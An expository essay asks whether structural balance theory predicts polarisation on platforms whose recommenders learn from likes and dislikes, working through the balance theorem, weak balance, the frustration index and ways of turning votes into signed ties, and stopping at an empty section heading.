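# Does structural balance theory predict polarisation when recommenders learn from likes and dislikes?

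## The question and the argument behind it

Structural balance theory is a theory of friendly and hostile relations that began in social psychology and is now studied mostly in network science. According to the theory, only some combinations of liking and disliking fit together, and people tend to move away from those that do not. Its best-known theorem is that a network in which all the relations fit together splits into at most two groups, friendly inside and hostile to each other. Social media platforms use their users' likes and dislikes to decide who sees whose posts, which raises the question of whether the theorem predicts that these platforms will polarise their users.

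Take three users of a discussion site, Ana, Ben and Carla. Ana and Ben regularly upvote each other's comments, as do Ben and Carla, but Ana and Carla downvote each other. The three relations conflict because Ben is friendly with two people who are at odds. Suppose the site ranks each person's feed using predictions learned from these votes. It will probably show Ana many of Ben's comments and few of Carla's, unless it treats Ana's angry replies to Carla as a sign of interest, in which case it may show Ana more of them. Ben might then take a side. Ana and Carla might come to like each other after meeting often under Ben's posts. Or Ana might never see Carla's comments again, stop voting on them, and forget the quarrel. If people in Ben's position took sides across millions of such triangles, the site could split into two hostile camps.

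Researchers can build networks of this kind from real votes. Candellone, Babul and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization*, collected about 3.1 million votes on comments at Menéame, a Spanish news aggregator, between December 2022 and August 2023. For each pair of users, they added up the votes in both directions, counting an upvote as plus one and a downvote as minus one. A pair who mostly downvote each other therefore gets a negative number, and a pair with no votes, or with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes, gets zero. The network contains the triangles, but no recommender learns from them, because Menéame shows everyone the same main feed and doesn't personalise recommendations.

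### Signed networks and triads

A signed network is a set of people joined by ties, where each tie is either positive (friendly) or negative (hostile). Two people may also have no tie. A triad is three people who are all tied to one another. If we ignore which person is which, a triad can have four patterns of signs. In balance theory, each positive tie counts as +1 and each negative tie as −1, and a triad is balanced if the product of its three ties is positive. The sayings in the table come from *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026), where they illustrate the patterns.

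| Ties in the triad | Product | Balanced? | Saying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three positive | + | Yes | The friend of my friend is my friend |
| One positive, two negative | + | Yes | The enemy of my enemy is my friend |
| Two positive, one negative | − | No | The friend of my friend is my enemy |
| Three negative | − | No | The enemy of my enemy is my enemy |

Ana, Ben and Carla have two positive ties and one negative, so their triad is unbalanced. Changing any one of the three signs would balance it. Balancing a triad is harder in a larger network, because the tie between Ana and Ben usually belongs to other triads too, and changing its sign to balance one may unbalance another.

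The same multiplication works for longer cycles, which are closed chains of ties that pass through each person only once. A cycle is balanced if its signs multiply to plus, which happens whenever it has an even number of negative ties (including zero). A network is balanced if every cycle in it is balanced.

### From one person's attitudes to whole networks

Structural balance theory began with the psychologist Fritz Heider, whose *Attitudes and Cognitive Organization* (1946) was about a single person's mind rather than networks. His basic unit consists of a person p, another person o, and some x, which may be a thing, an idea, an event or, in some cases, a third person. The person p has attitudes towards o and x, and a belief about how o and x are connected. Heider proposed that these tend to agree with one another. People like what their friends like, admire the clothes of someone they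 love, and want their two friends to get on. When the attitudes and beliefs disagree, forces push p to change an attitude, do something about the situation, or see it differently. If no change is possible, p is left with tension.

All of this takes place in what Heider called p's "life space". In his notation, even "o likes p" means that p thinks o likes p. On this account, Ben feels a strain only if he thinks Ana and Carla dislike each other, whether or not they actually do.

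Heider reached his list of balanced triads partly by treating liking as if it were equality. If a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c; if a equals b but b differs from c, then a differs from c. The analogy also allows three things that all differ from one another, which would make three mutual dislikes consistent. Heider left this case off the list because it was "too indetermined" and did not seem to him a good psychological balance. The omission affects how many camps the theory permits, because accepting three mutual enemies would allow three hostile groups. Heider also thought that friendly ties can conflict. A man may like both his girlfriend and his best friend and still not want them to fall in love with each other.

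The step from minds to groups came ten years later. The social psychologist Theodore Newcomb had already suggested in 1953 that a similar triangle could describe relations between people as an observer records them, as well as how one of those people experiences them. In the same year, the mathematician Frank Harary published the mathematics of balance in signed networks. Barnes and Harary (1983), in *Graph Theory in Network Analysis*, date the explicit linking of the two fields in their title to 1953. Cartwright and Harary (1956), in *Structural Balance*, then combined the psychology and the mathematics. They represented Heider's persons and objects as points and his attitudes as signed lines, and called the figure balanced if all its cycles, however long, are positive. Their definition does not refer to anybody's mind. It can describe a circle of friends, and they thought it might also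 apply to communication networks, power structures or perhaps neural networks.

Cartwright and Harary distinguished disliking someone from merely not liking them, so they did not treat a missing tie as a negative one. In support, they reanalysed an experiment by the psychologist N. Jordan, who had asked people to imagine themselves in 64 situations and rate how unpleasant each one was. Jordan had counted "has no sort of bond or relationship with" as a negative relation, and the balanced situations averaged 46 and the unbalanced ones 57, with higher scores meaning more unpleasant. When Cartwright and Harary counted "no bond" as no tie, the balanced situations averaged 39, the unbalanced ones 66, and those that no longer formed a closed triangle 51. The reanalysis is not a strict test, because Jordan specified only one kind of relation for each pair and his subjects had to fill in the rest,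 but it gives some reason to think that people do not experience an absent relation as a hostile one. The distinction matters on a large platform, where most pairs of users have never reacted to each other.

In Heider's theory, tension gives a person a reason to change, but Cartwright and Harary's definition of balance applies to a group whether or not anyone in it feels tension. They did not assume that groups would become balanced, and wrote that whether a tendency towards balance shows up in any particular kind of situation was "a matter for empirical determination".

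### Recommenders and feedback loops

A recommender is a system that chooses and orders the content each user sees, using predictions learned from users' behaviour. *Better Feeds*, a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes recommenders as systems that "select, filter, and personalize" what people encounter online. A typical example is the For You feed on the social network X, which gathers posts from the accounts a user follows and from the rest of the platform. A model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, and the feed ranks the posts by a weighted combination of these estimates.

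*X's algorithm source code drops*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land, lists fifteen of these reactions, including liking a post, reposting it, following its author and lingering over it. Four are explicit dislikes, meaning deliberate negative signals: marking a post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The list counts replies as positive signals, although a reply may be an insult. It therefore helps to have a separate word, engagement, for any recorded reaction to a post, whatever the feeling behind it.

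A recommender that keeps learning from its users creates a feedback loop. Users' reactions train the recommender, which changes what they see, and what they see changes their next reactions. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) treats the loop as a property of every recommender that uses machine learning, and calls it potentially never-ending. In the example, Ana's downvotes train the site to predict more downvotes, so it shows her less of Carla. Her later votes then go to other people, and the site trains on those votes next, so its record of whom Ana likes comes to depend partly on whom it has shown her.

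The outcome of such a loop is hard to predict. *Social Physics* (2026) describes a "diversity paradox", in which recommenders can widen the range of things each person chooses while narrowing the range across the population. Something similar could happen with ties, so that a feed makes each user's circle more agreeable and the whole network more divided, or the reverse. The same work notes that such systems often run without an untreated control group, which makes it hard to know how people would have behaved with a different feed.

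### Three kinds of polarisation

Political scientists use "polarisation" for at least three things. Ideological polarisation is the distance between the political opinions of groups. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. Structural polarisation is the division of a network into groups with friendly ties within them and few or hostile ties between them. These often occur together but can occur separately. For example, colleagues may disagree sharply about taxation but enjoy each other's company, and two neighbourhoods that vote the same way may have feuded for years.

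The balance theorem concerns only ties, so it could directly predict only structural polarisation. Researchers often move from one kind of polarisation to another. *Echo chamber effects in signed networks* (2024) describes the degree of balance in a network as "strongly tied" to the social and political phenomenon of polarisation. Vaccario and colleagues report that many studies use measures of balance as measures of polarisation, including several on the US Congress that found a steady rise between 1979 and 2016. This is reasonable enough in a legislature, where one expects opposing groups from the start and wants to know how far apart they are. It works badly where nearly everyone is on good terms, because such a network scores as highly balanced even though nobody would call it polarised.

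### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting polarisation from feeds that learn from likes and dislikes can now be set out in steps. The conclusion needs all four premises:

1. Likes and dislikes amount to friendly and hostile ties between people.
2. The resulting network moves towards balance.
3. The recommender supplies or strengthens that movement.
4. The end state is two sizeable hostile camps, and this counts as polarisation.

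Premise 1 is easy to overlook because "like" and "dislike" can each mean two things. *Signed Networks in Social Media* (2010) says that balance theory "can be viewed as a model of likes and dislikes", meaning how people regard one another. On a platform, a like is a click on a button under a post. Someone who downvotes a comment may dislike its author, or may only think the comment is wrong. The Menéame network is based on the assumption that the sum of enough such votes between two people indicates something about their relationship.

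Premise 2 is a claim about change, so finding many balanced triads in a network does not establish it. Their number may have been constant for years. The argument requires a process that turns unbalanced triads into balanced ones faster than new unbalanced ones appear. The classical candidate is Heider's tension, which depends on people noticing the inconsistencies around them.

The third premise covers two possibilities. People may already tend towards balance, with the feed speeding up the process, or they may have no such tendency and the feed may produce balance by itself. There are reasons to take both seriously. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which a small initial difference between groups grows until the population is polarised, although that loop involves only recommendations and opinions, not the signs of ties. Some recommenders also act on the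 ties themselves. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Franco, Couto and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies systems that suggest new contacts, largely by matching people who resemble each other or already share contacts. Introducing a friend of a friend closes a triangle, and the new tie will be either friendly or hostile.

Premise 4 needs the word "sizeable" because the theorem allows one of the two groups to be empty, as Cartwright and Harary pointed out. A network in which every tie is friendly is therefore just as balanced as one split in half, so balance alone can't explain why a platform would end up divided rather than friendly throughout. The premise also doesn't specify what divides the camps. If the supporters of two football clubs used a site only to upvote their own side and downvote the other, the site's network would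 be structurally polarised, whatever their politics.

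## What the balance theorem proves

Harary's balance theorem connects the signs of a network's cycles with the way its people fall into groups. Diaz-Diaz, Candellone and colleagues (2025), in *Signed Networks*, give a version that holds for networks of any shape. In plain words:

*A signed network is balanced (every cycle in it multiplies to plus) if and only if there is a way to divide its people into two groups, one of them possibly empty, so that every positive tie joins people in the same group and every negative tie joins people in different groups.*

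The theorem is an "if and only if" statement, so its proof has two halves. The first is to derive the signs of the cycles from the groups, and the second is to find the groups given the signs of the cycles.

### The proof

If the two groups exist, each positive tie in a cycle connects people in the same group, and each negative tie connects people in different groups. A cycle ends where it starts, so it must cross between the groups an even number of times. It therefore has an even number of negative ties, and the signs of its ties multiply to plus.

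For the other half, suppose that the signs in every cycle multiply to plus. Assume for now that a chain of ties links any two people in the network. Pick a starting person and label them plus. Then label everyone else with the product of the signs along a path from the starting person to them. The people labelled plus form one group and those labelled minus form the other.

This works only if every path from Ana to Eva has the same sign. Going out along one path and back along another makes a round trip, and the two paths have the same sign if the signs along the round trip multiply to plus. If the paths share nobody between Ana and Eva, the round trip is a cycle, which is positive by assumption. If they do share someone, the round trip breaks up into smaller ones. Each of these is either a cycle, which is again positive, or a single tie crossed once in each direction, which is positive because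 any sign times itself is plus, so the whole round trip is positive.

Suppose Ben and Carla share a tie. One route from Ana to Carla goes to Ben and then across this tie, so Carla's label equals Ben's label times the sign of the tie. (The round-trip argument covers this route even if it passes through Carla on the way to Ben.) Ben and Carla therefore have the same label if the tie is positive and opposite labels if it is negative. The same is true of every other tie, so the two groups are the ones the theorem requires.

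### Six users

To see the labelling at work, add three more users, David, Eva and Finn, to the discussion site from the earlier example. The six have eight ties. Six of the ties form a ring (Ana, Ben, Carla, David, Eva, Finn and back to Ana), and the other two, Ana–Carla and Ben–David, cut across it. Suppose that Ben has taken Ana's side against Carla, and that the signs are as follows:

- Positive: Ana–Ben, Carla–David, David–Eva, Finn–Ana
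- Negative: Ben–Carla, Eva–Finn, Ana–Carla, Ben–David

Starting from Ana, the labels are:

| Person | Path from Ana | Signs along the path | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (start) | | + |
| Ben | Ana–Ben | + | + |
| Carla | Ana–Carla | − | − |
| David | Ana–Carla–David | −, + | − |
| Eva | Ana–Carla–David–Eva | −, +, + | − |
| Finn | Ana–Finn | + | + |

These paths use five of the eight ties. The other three, Ben–Carla, Ben–David and Eva–Finn, are negative, and each joins someone with a plus to someone with a minus, as balance requires. The network is therefore balanced, with Ana, Ben and Finn in one camp and Carla, David and Eva in the other. Three checks were enough to show that all seven of its cycles are positive. The method is just as simple for millions of users, because a computer needs to look at each tie only once or twice.

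### What the theorem leaves open

The signs in the proof are fixed, so the theorem describes a state and not a process. *Positive and Negative Relationships* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) illustrates balance with the alliances among six European powers between 1872 and 1907, which shifted until two hostile blocs faced each other. The theorem describes the final arrangement but doesn't explain why the powers reached it. By contrast, according to Vaccario and colleagues, imbalance among states rose and fell between 1946 and 1999 with no steady trend towards balance. Explaining why a network moves towards balance, and whether it ends up with one camp or two, requires something beyond the theorem.

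Checking the triads is not always enough to establish balance. Take four people in a ring with three positive ties and one negative tie, and no ties across the ring. This network has no triads, so none is unbalanced, but the signs around the ring multiply to a negative, so the network is unbalanced. Something similar happens among the six users if the tie between Eva and Finn turns positive. The two triads, Ana–Ben–Carla and Ben–Carla–David, are still balanced, but four of the network's seven cycles include the tie between Eva and Finn, and all four are now negative.

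Checking triads is enough to establish balance when everyone is tied to everyone, because ties running across any longer cycle cut it into triads. For a ring of four, one tie across makes two triads. Multiplying the signs of both triads gives the sign of the ring, since the tie across appears twice and cancels out. So if both triads are balanced, the ring is too. Easley and Kleinberg state the theorem for this case and note that it suits groups small enough for everyone to have a view of everyone else, such as a classroom or a small company. A thousand users would need 499,500 ties. On a large platform, therefore, a high share of balanced triads indicates that people's immediate surroundings are consistent, which is weaker than balance of the whole network.

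The theorem also determines the camps uniquely only within a connected part of the network. Suppose a site has two parts, each containing two hostile camps, and nobody in one part has ever reacted to anybody in the other. The network is balanced, but there are two equally good ways to merge the four camps into two. With twenty separate parts there are 2<sup>19</sup>, or 524,288, ways. The theorem's "two groups" might then be forty groups of people, each hostile to only one of the others.

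Even within one connected piece of the network, the theorem rules out negative ties inside a camp but doesn't require any positive ones. If a thousand users have downvoted the same spammer and reacted to no one else, the network has no cycles, so it is balanced. One camp is the spammer, and the other is the thousand users, who have no ties to one another.

The theorem uses only the sign of a tie, not its strength. Cartwright and Harary admitted that liking comes in degrees and that their treatment left this out. In the Menéame network, a pair counts as hostile whether there is one net downvote between them or two hundred. The theorem also needs a single sign for each pair. When Cartwright and Harary extended their definition to one-way relations, they counted the two directions between a pair as a cycle of length two, so if Ana likes Ben and Ben dislikes Ana, the pair is already unbalanced.

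### How rare balance is

Balance in a densely connected group is very unlikely to arise by chance. Ten people who are all tied to one another have 45 ties, each positive or negative, so there are 2<sup>45</sup> possible patterns of signs, or about 35 trillion. By the theorem, each balanced pattern corresponds to one way of dividing the ten people into two groups. There are 2<sup>10</sup> ways to put each person in one group or the other, but swapping the groups makes no difference, which leaves 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512. If a coin toss decided every sign, the chance of a balanced network would be about one in 69 billion.

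With fewer ties, balance is much more likely to arise by chance. In a connected network of *n* people and *m* ties, 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> of the 2<sup>*m*</sup> patterns are balanced, or one in 2<sup>*m*−*n*+1</sup>. For the six users, this is one in eight. The exponent is 3 because three ties are left to check after the labelling, and each has an even chance of fitting if its sign is decided by a coin toss. A network without cycles is always balanced because it has no ties left to check.

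Most of the 512 patterns have two sizeable camps, with at least three people on each side in 456 of them. In another 45 a pair faces the other eight, in 10 a single person faces the other nine, and in one everyone is friendly. But this count treats all patterns as equally likely, and Vaccario and colleagues report that positive ties are much more common than negative ones in real social networks. Suppose each of the 45 ties among the ten people has a 90 per cent chance of being positive, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are positive is then about 0.9 per cent, which is some forty million times the combined chance of the ten patterns in which one person faces nine. Larger minorities are rarer still. Under these conditions, nearly every network that is balanced by chance is friendly throughout.

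So balance in a dense network suggests a cause, but the cause may simply be that people tend to be friendly. The same problem affects measures of partial balance, such as the share of triads that are balanced. If signs were assigned at random, half of all triads would be balanced when positive and negative signs were equally likely, and about three quarters when 90 per cent of signs were positive.

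### More than two camps

Structural balance allows at most two camps because it treats three mutual enemies as unbalanced, and Heider had doubts about that case from the start. In 1967 the sociologist James Davis proposed a looser condition, now called weak balance. A network is weakly balanced if no cycle has exactly one negative tie. Three mutual enemies satisfy this condition, but two friends of Ben who dislike each other still violate it.

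Davis proved that a network is weakly balanced if and only if its people can be divided into one or more groups, with only positive ties inside groups and only negative ties between them. To find the groups in a weakly balanced network, we put two people in the same group whenever a chain of positive ties connects them. Every positive tie then lies inside a group. If a negative tie also lay inside a group, it would form a cycle with the positive chain between its two ends, and that cycle would have exactly one negative tie, which weak balance forbids. Conversely, if such groups exist, no cycle can have exactly one negative tie, because the positive ties would keep everyone on the cycle in the same group, while the negative tie would have to connect two different groups.

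Weak balance allows many more arrangements. Ten people who are all tied to one another can form 115,975 weakly balanced patterns, one for each way of sorting them into groups. Only 512 of these have one or two groups. The patterns range from a single group in which everyone is friends to ten groups of one person each, where everyone is an enemy of everyone else.

This matters because the fourth premise of the argument about recommenders requires two camps. If a site has supporters of three football clubs, and each group downvotes the other two, the network has three camps that look stable. The network is unbalanced under Harary's condition, which implies that some of the relationships should change, but not under Davis's. Neither theorem shows which condition better describes how people behave, because each establishes only what its own condition implies.

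### How far a network is from balance

Few real networks satisfy either condition exactly, so researchers need to measure how close they come. The frustration index is the smallest number of ties whose signs must change to make a network balanced. Equivalently, it is the smallest number of ties that don't fit when the people are divided into two groups, counting negative ties inside a group and positive ties between groups, across all possible divisions.

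Suppose that Eva and Finn have made up, as before, and that Ben and Carla then make up too. All six ties around the ring are now positive, and there are two quarrels across it, Ana–Carla and Ben–David. If all six people are in one group, the two quarrels don't fit. If they are in two groups, the dividing line has to cut the ring in at least two places, and each cut separates two friends. Either way at least two ties don't fit, so the frustration index is 2. Of the 32 possible divisions, five reach this minimum:

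| Division | Ties that don't fit |
|---|---|
| All six together | Ana–Carla, Ben–David |
| Ana, Ben, Finn / Carla, David, Eva | Ben–Carla, Eva–Finn |
| Ana, Ben / Carla, David, Eva, Finn | Ben–Carla, Finn–Ana |
| Ana, Ben, Eva, Finn / Carla, David | Ben–Carla, David–Eva |
| Ben, Carla / Ana, David, Eva, Finn | Ana–Ben, Carla–David |

The network is therefore as close to general friendship, which would take two reconciliations, as it is to a split down the middle, which would take two broken friendships. Both states are balanced, so even if we knew that the six users were heading for the nearest balanced state, we couldn't tell whether the site would become friendlier or more divided.

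We could break this tie in distance by treating one kind of misfit as worse than the other. Vaccario and colleagues describe a version of the index, due to Doreian and Mrvar, that gives separate weights to negative ties inside a group and positive ties between groups. If negative ties inside a group get more weight, the four divided states become the nearest. If they get less, the friendly state does. The choice of weights is a psychological assumption that can't be derived from the mathematics.

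Removing ties can also balance the network, and the smallest number needed is again 2. If Ana and Carla stop reacting to each other, and Ben and David do the same, the six users are left with a ring of friendly ties. Newcomb similarly suggested that two people who don't get on may end their association. A feed that kept such pairs apart could therefore balance a network without creating camps.

The frustration index is hard to compute because the number of possible divisions doubles with each additional person, reaching about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> for a hundred people. The labelling method from the proof doesn't help, because in an unbalanced network different paths give the same person different labels. No known shortcut works for every network. When every tie is negative, a tie fits only if it runs between the two groups, so computing the index means finding the division that separates as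 many tied pairs as possible. This is the maximum cut problem. It is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for many other problems with no known fast method. Even so, Vaccario and colleagues report exact calculations for networks with up to 100,000 ties and estimates for networks with around 700,000.

Many studies use simpler measures, such as the share of balanced triads or of positive cycles. The three versions of the six-user network show how much these can disagree:

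| Network | Balanced triads | Positive cycles | Frustration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original signs | 2 of 2 | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| Eva and Finn make up | 2 of 2 | 3 of 7 | 1 |
| Ben and Carla make up too | 0 of 2 | 3 of 7 | 2 |

When balance is measured by triads, the first reconciliation changes nothing and the second eliminates balance completely. When it is measured by cycles, the first eliminates balance and the second changes nothing. The differences are unusually large because the network is so small, but they also arise in large networks, so a claim that one platform is "more balanced" than another needs to specify the measure.

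### Balance and polarisation

In a hypothetical office of 100 people who all know one another, everyone gets on except one pair. That pair appears in 98 of the office's 161,700 triads. Those 98 are unbalanced, and the other 99.9 per cent are balanced. In a second office, two groups of fifty are friendly inside and hostile to each other, and every triad is balanced. The two offices have almost the same share of balanced triads, although the first is nearly unanimous and the second is split in half.

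Some researchers nevertheless equate balance with polarisation, as Vendeville and Diaz-Diaz (2024) do explicitly in *Modelling echo chamber effects in signed networks*. The theorem supports them in the case of a legislature, where hostile ties are plentiful. A perfectly balanced network with many hostile ties has two camps, and a near-perfect score usually means that the camps are well separated. Young Pedersen and colleagues extend this approach to more than two camps by defining strong and weak polarisation to match strong and weak balance. They acknowledge the problem with near-unanimous networks, but according to Vaccario and colleagues, their measures don't exclude such networks.

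Górski, Atkisson and Hołyst (2023) do exclude them. They measure local polarisation by the share of triads with two or three negative ties, so a triad of friends counts as unpolarised. They call a whole network polarised only if it divides into more than one group under weak balance. On the local measure, the office with one quarrel scores zero and the office split in half scores about 76 per cent, which matches what most people would mean by the word. (Górski and Hołyst are also among the authors of the review by Vaccario and colleagues, which favours this approach.)

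The local measure can also be high when there aren't two camps. It would be 100 per cent in an office where everyone was everyone else's enemy, and 50 per cent in one where coin tosses decided the sign of each relationship. It can detect widespread hostility, but not whether that hostility is between groups.

Balance is also a poor scale of polarisation because it can fall as polarisation rises. Suppose the friendly office becomes the divided one as ties between the two halves turn hostile one at a time. The number of hostile ties rises steadily from 0 to 2,500, but the frustration index starts at zero, becomes positive with the first hostile tie, and returns to zero only when the last friendship between the halves ends. In the early stages, therefore, the office becomes more polarised and less balanced. For a platform where most reactions are likes, a balance score is useful only alongside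 the number of hostile ties and the sizes of the camps.

Balance can also accompany either better or worse performance. Vaccario and colleagues describe a study of a trading company in which employees did better than their own monthly average when the relations around them were more balanced. Among Wikipedia editors, where undoing someone's edit counted as a negative tie, more balanced teams produced worse articles, apparently because editors judged contributions by who had made them. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that balance may reflect either a lack of friction or a division into factions.

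Echo chambers, by contrast, concern what people hear and repeat. Vendeville and Diaz-Diaz simulated a piece of news spreading among 250 people in two groups. Each person who shared it gave it one of two opposing slants, such as praise or criticism of a government decision. People who got the news through a positive tie kept its slant, and those who got it through a negative tie reversed it. The echo chamber score ranges from −1 to +1, where +1 means that everyone in one group used one slant and everyone in the other used the opposite.

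Among networks with more balanced than unbalanced triads, more balance produced stronger echo chambers, but a small excess of balanced triads was enough to produce them. This is clearest when everyone is tied to everyone else and always passes the news on. The slant a person adopts then depends on the sign of one tie, while the balance of a triad depends on three. If a quarter of the ties have the wrong sign (negative inside a group or positive between groups), the slant is reversed for a quarter of the people, and the echo chamber score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The score for triads, which is the share of balanced ones minus the share of unbalanced ones, is 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 0.125. Only about 56 per cent of the triads are balanced, compared with 50 per cent if signs were assigned by coin toss, yet the echo chamber effect is at half its maximum.

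Vendeville and Diaz-Diaz even found echo chambers in networks with the reverse of the balanced pattern, where people were hostile to their own group and friendly with the other. If most people heard the news second-hand, it kept its original slant in the group where it started, because it arrived there through two negative ties or two positive ones, but it reached the other group through one tie of each sign, which reversed the slant. The echo chambers disappeared when people shared the news at different times instead of all in step, although traces of them survived in a version of the model where people needed to hear the news from several contacts before sharing it.

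## Whether likes and dislikes are ties between people

Balance theory is about ties between people, but people like and dislike posts. Researchers derive ties from these votes in two main ways. They add up the votes that two people cast on each other's posts, or they measure how often the two agree when they vote on the same posts, whoever wrote them. The two methods can give opposite results for the same pair.

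### Two routes from votes to ties

The direct route is the one that Candellone and colleagues took with Menéame. If *v*(*i*→*j*) is the number of upvotes minus downvotes that person *i* has given person *j*'s posts, the tie between them is

*A<sub>ij</sub>* = *v*(*i*→*j*) + *v*(*j*→*i*)

For the agreement route, let *v<sub>ik</sub>* be person *i*'s vote on post *k* (+1 or −1), and take the sum over all the posts that both people voted on:

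*S<sub>ij</sub>* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *v<sub>ik</sub>* *v<sub>jk</sub>*

Each product is +1 if the two votes match and −1 if they don't, so *S<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements.

Suppose that each of the six users from the earlier example has written one post, and that Ana, Ben and Carla have voted as follows:

| Author of the post | Ana's vote | Ben's vote | Carla's vote |
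|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | | +1 | −1 |
| Ben | +1 | | +1 |
| Carla | −1 | +1 | |
| David | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Eva | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Finn | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The two formulas give these ties:

| Pair | Direct route | Agreement route |
|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben | 1 + 1 = +2 | 3 − 1 = +2 |
| Ben–Carla | 1 + 1 = +2 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Ana–Carla | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

Suppose Ben and Carla upvote each other but disagree about everybody else. They count as friends if we infer their tie from their votes on each other, which makes their triad with any third person unbalanced. If we instead infer the tie from whether they agree about others, they count as enemies and the same triad is balanced.

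The two routes are connected through what people think of third parties. Ana and Ben agree about Carla when their direct ties to her have the same sign. The triad is balanced exactly when they agree about her and their own tie is positive, or they disagree about her and their own tie is negative. In a network built by the direct route, balance therefore means that friends agree about other people and enemies disagree about them, which is close to Heider's original idea.

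Raw agreement is misleading where most votes are positive. If 90 per cent of everyone's votes are upvotes, two people who vote independently will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup>), and the formula will make almost everyone friends. Diaz-Diaz and colleagues give the example of two senators who sponsor a bill that everybody supports, which is no evidence of how the two get on. One remedy is to use the correlation between two people's votes, which runs from −1 to +1 and is positive only if they agree more often than they would by chance, given how often each of them upvotes. This can turn a positive tie into a negative one. For example, two people who each dislike a tenth of the posts, but never the same ones, agree on 80 per cent of them but have a correlation of about −0.1.

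### One dimension of taste

Suppose every post on a site is either for or against the government, and every user upvotes one side and downvotes the other. Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be user *i*'s side and *q<sub>k</sub>* be post *k*'s side, each +1 or −1. User *i*'s vote on post *k* is then *v<sub>ik</sub>* = *s<sub>i</sub>q<sub>k</sub>*. When users *i* and *j* vote on the same post, the product of their votes is *s<sub>i</sub>s<sub>j</sub>*, because *q<sub>k</sub>* appears twice and cancels out. Ties are therefore positive between people on the same side and negative between people on opposite sides, so by the balance theorem the network is perfectly balanced. Pham, Korbel and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical social triad statistics can be explained with dyadic homophylic interactions*, note that triads are trivially balanced whenever a single shared opinion sets the ties. The direct route gives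 the same result if people write the kind of post they would upvote.

This balance requires no social process or feedback. The users could vote alone, in random order, without knowing that the others exist. Each camp is the group of users who hold one of the two opinions on the question. A researcher who found perfect balance in such a network would learn that people disagree about one thing, but not whether they take sides in each other's quarrels or whether a feed has divided them.

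The result depends on everyone being either for or against, and may not hold on a scale with a middle. Take five posts spaced evenly from left to right, and suppose that Ana likes the three on the left, Ben the three in the middle and Carla the three on the right, and that they dislike the rest. Ana and Ben agree on three of the five, and so do Ben and Carla, but Ana and Carla agree only on the middle one. This gives two positive ties and one negative, so a moderate who mostly agrees with people on both sides is enough to unbalance the network.

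### Two or more dimensions

Recommenders commonly work with more than one dimension of taste. Tang, Aggarwal and Liu (2016), in *Recommendations in Signed Social Networks*, describe matrix factorisation, one of the most popular recommendation techniques. It represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the results to predict the user's score for the item. With two numbers per list, a user's taste is a direction on a flat surface. The prediction is positive for items within 90 degrees of that direction and negative for those beyond it.

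If the items are spread evenly across all directions, two users whose tastes are θ degrees apart disagree on θ/180 of them, so they agree on most items when θ is below 90. With Ana at 0 degrees, Ben at 80 and Carla at 160, Ana and Ben agree on 56 per cent of items, as do Ben and Carla, but Ana and Carla agree on only 11 per cent. The triad again has two positive ties and one negative, but this time no user is a moderate in the middle of a scale.

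Two dimensions also allow a third camp. Three groups clustered around 0, 120 and 240 degrees would all disagree with one another more than they agree. Such a network satisfies weak balance but not structural balance. In general, *d* dimensions of taste allow up to *d* + 1 mutually hostile camps, so the theorem's limit of two camps matches the one-dimensional case.

How much balance would random tastes produce? Suppose that tastes are spread evenly in all directions, and take Ana and Ben at an angle θ. Carla's ties to the two of them have the same sign with probability 1 − θ/180, by the same reasoning as for items. If Ana and Ben are friendly (θ below 90), the triad is balanced when Carla's two ties match. If they are hostile, it is balanced when her ties differ, which has probability θ/180. In both cases the chance of balance is

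1 − *m*/180, where *m* is the smaller of θ and 180 − θ

and the share of balanced triads follows from the average of *m*. In one dimension, tastes point either the same way or in opposite ways, so *m* is always 0. In two dimensions, *m* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90, so it averages 45. In three, right angles are more common because a sphere has more surface near its equator than near its poles, and the average is exactly one radian, or 57.3 degrees. As dimensions are added, almost all pairs of tastes end up close to a right angle.

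| Dimensions of taste | Average of *m* (degrees) | Balanced triads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 45 | 75% |
| 3 | 57.3 | 68% |
| 4 | 63.2 | 65% |
| 10 | 74.6 | 59% |
| 100 | 85.4 | 53% |
| No limit | 90 | 50% |

This affects how researchers should judge balance in real data. A common null model keeps the ties and shuffles their signs, which leaves about half of the triads balanced when positive and negative ties are equally common. Compared with that baseline, a real agreement network with 75 per cent of its triads balanced would look strongly balanced, even though two dimensions of taste would account for the whole difference. Real tastes are also spread unevenly. Where one political division dominates people's votes, the network behaves almost as if it had a single dimension, and the expected share of balanced triads rises towards 100 per cent.

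### Correlations have to fit together

The same geometry limits which correlations can occur together. If Ana, Ben and Carla have all voted on the same posts, the correlation between two of them is the cosine of the angle between their voting records, measured from each person's average vote. If Ana's correlation with Ben is *r* and Ben's with Carla is *t*, Ana's correlation with Carla must be at least

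*rt* − √((1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>)(1 − *t*<sup>2</sup>))

When *r* and *t* are both positive, this lower limit is above zero only if *r*<sup>2</sup> + *t*<sup>2</sup> is greater than 1. If two correlations are 0.8, the third must be at least 0.28. If they are 0.5, the third can be as low as −0.5, so the friend of a friend may be an enemy. When one or both of the known correlations are negative, the same condition determines whether the third must have the sign that balances the triad.

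A routine way of cleaning data can therefore create balance. Researchers often drop weak correlations and keep only the strong ones as ties. If they keep those beyond 0.71 in either direction, any two squares add up to more than 1, and every triad that remains is balanced by arithmetic. Diaz-Diaz and colleagues advise against such cut-offs for a different reason, which is that they make networks look more clustered than they are. They also warn that a table of correlations is not automatically a network. (If each pair has voted on a different set of posts, the arithmetic no longer guarantees anything.)

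### Balance from shared attributes

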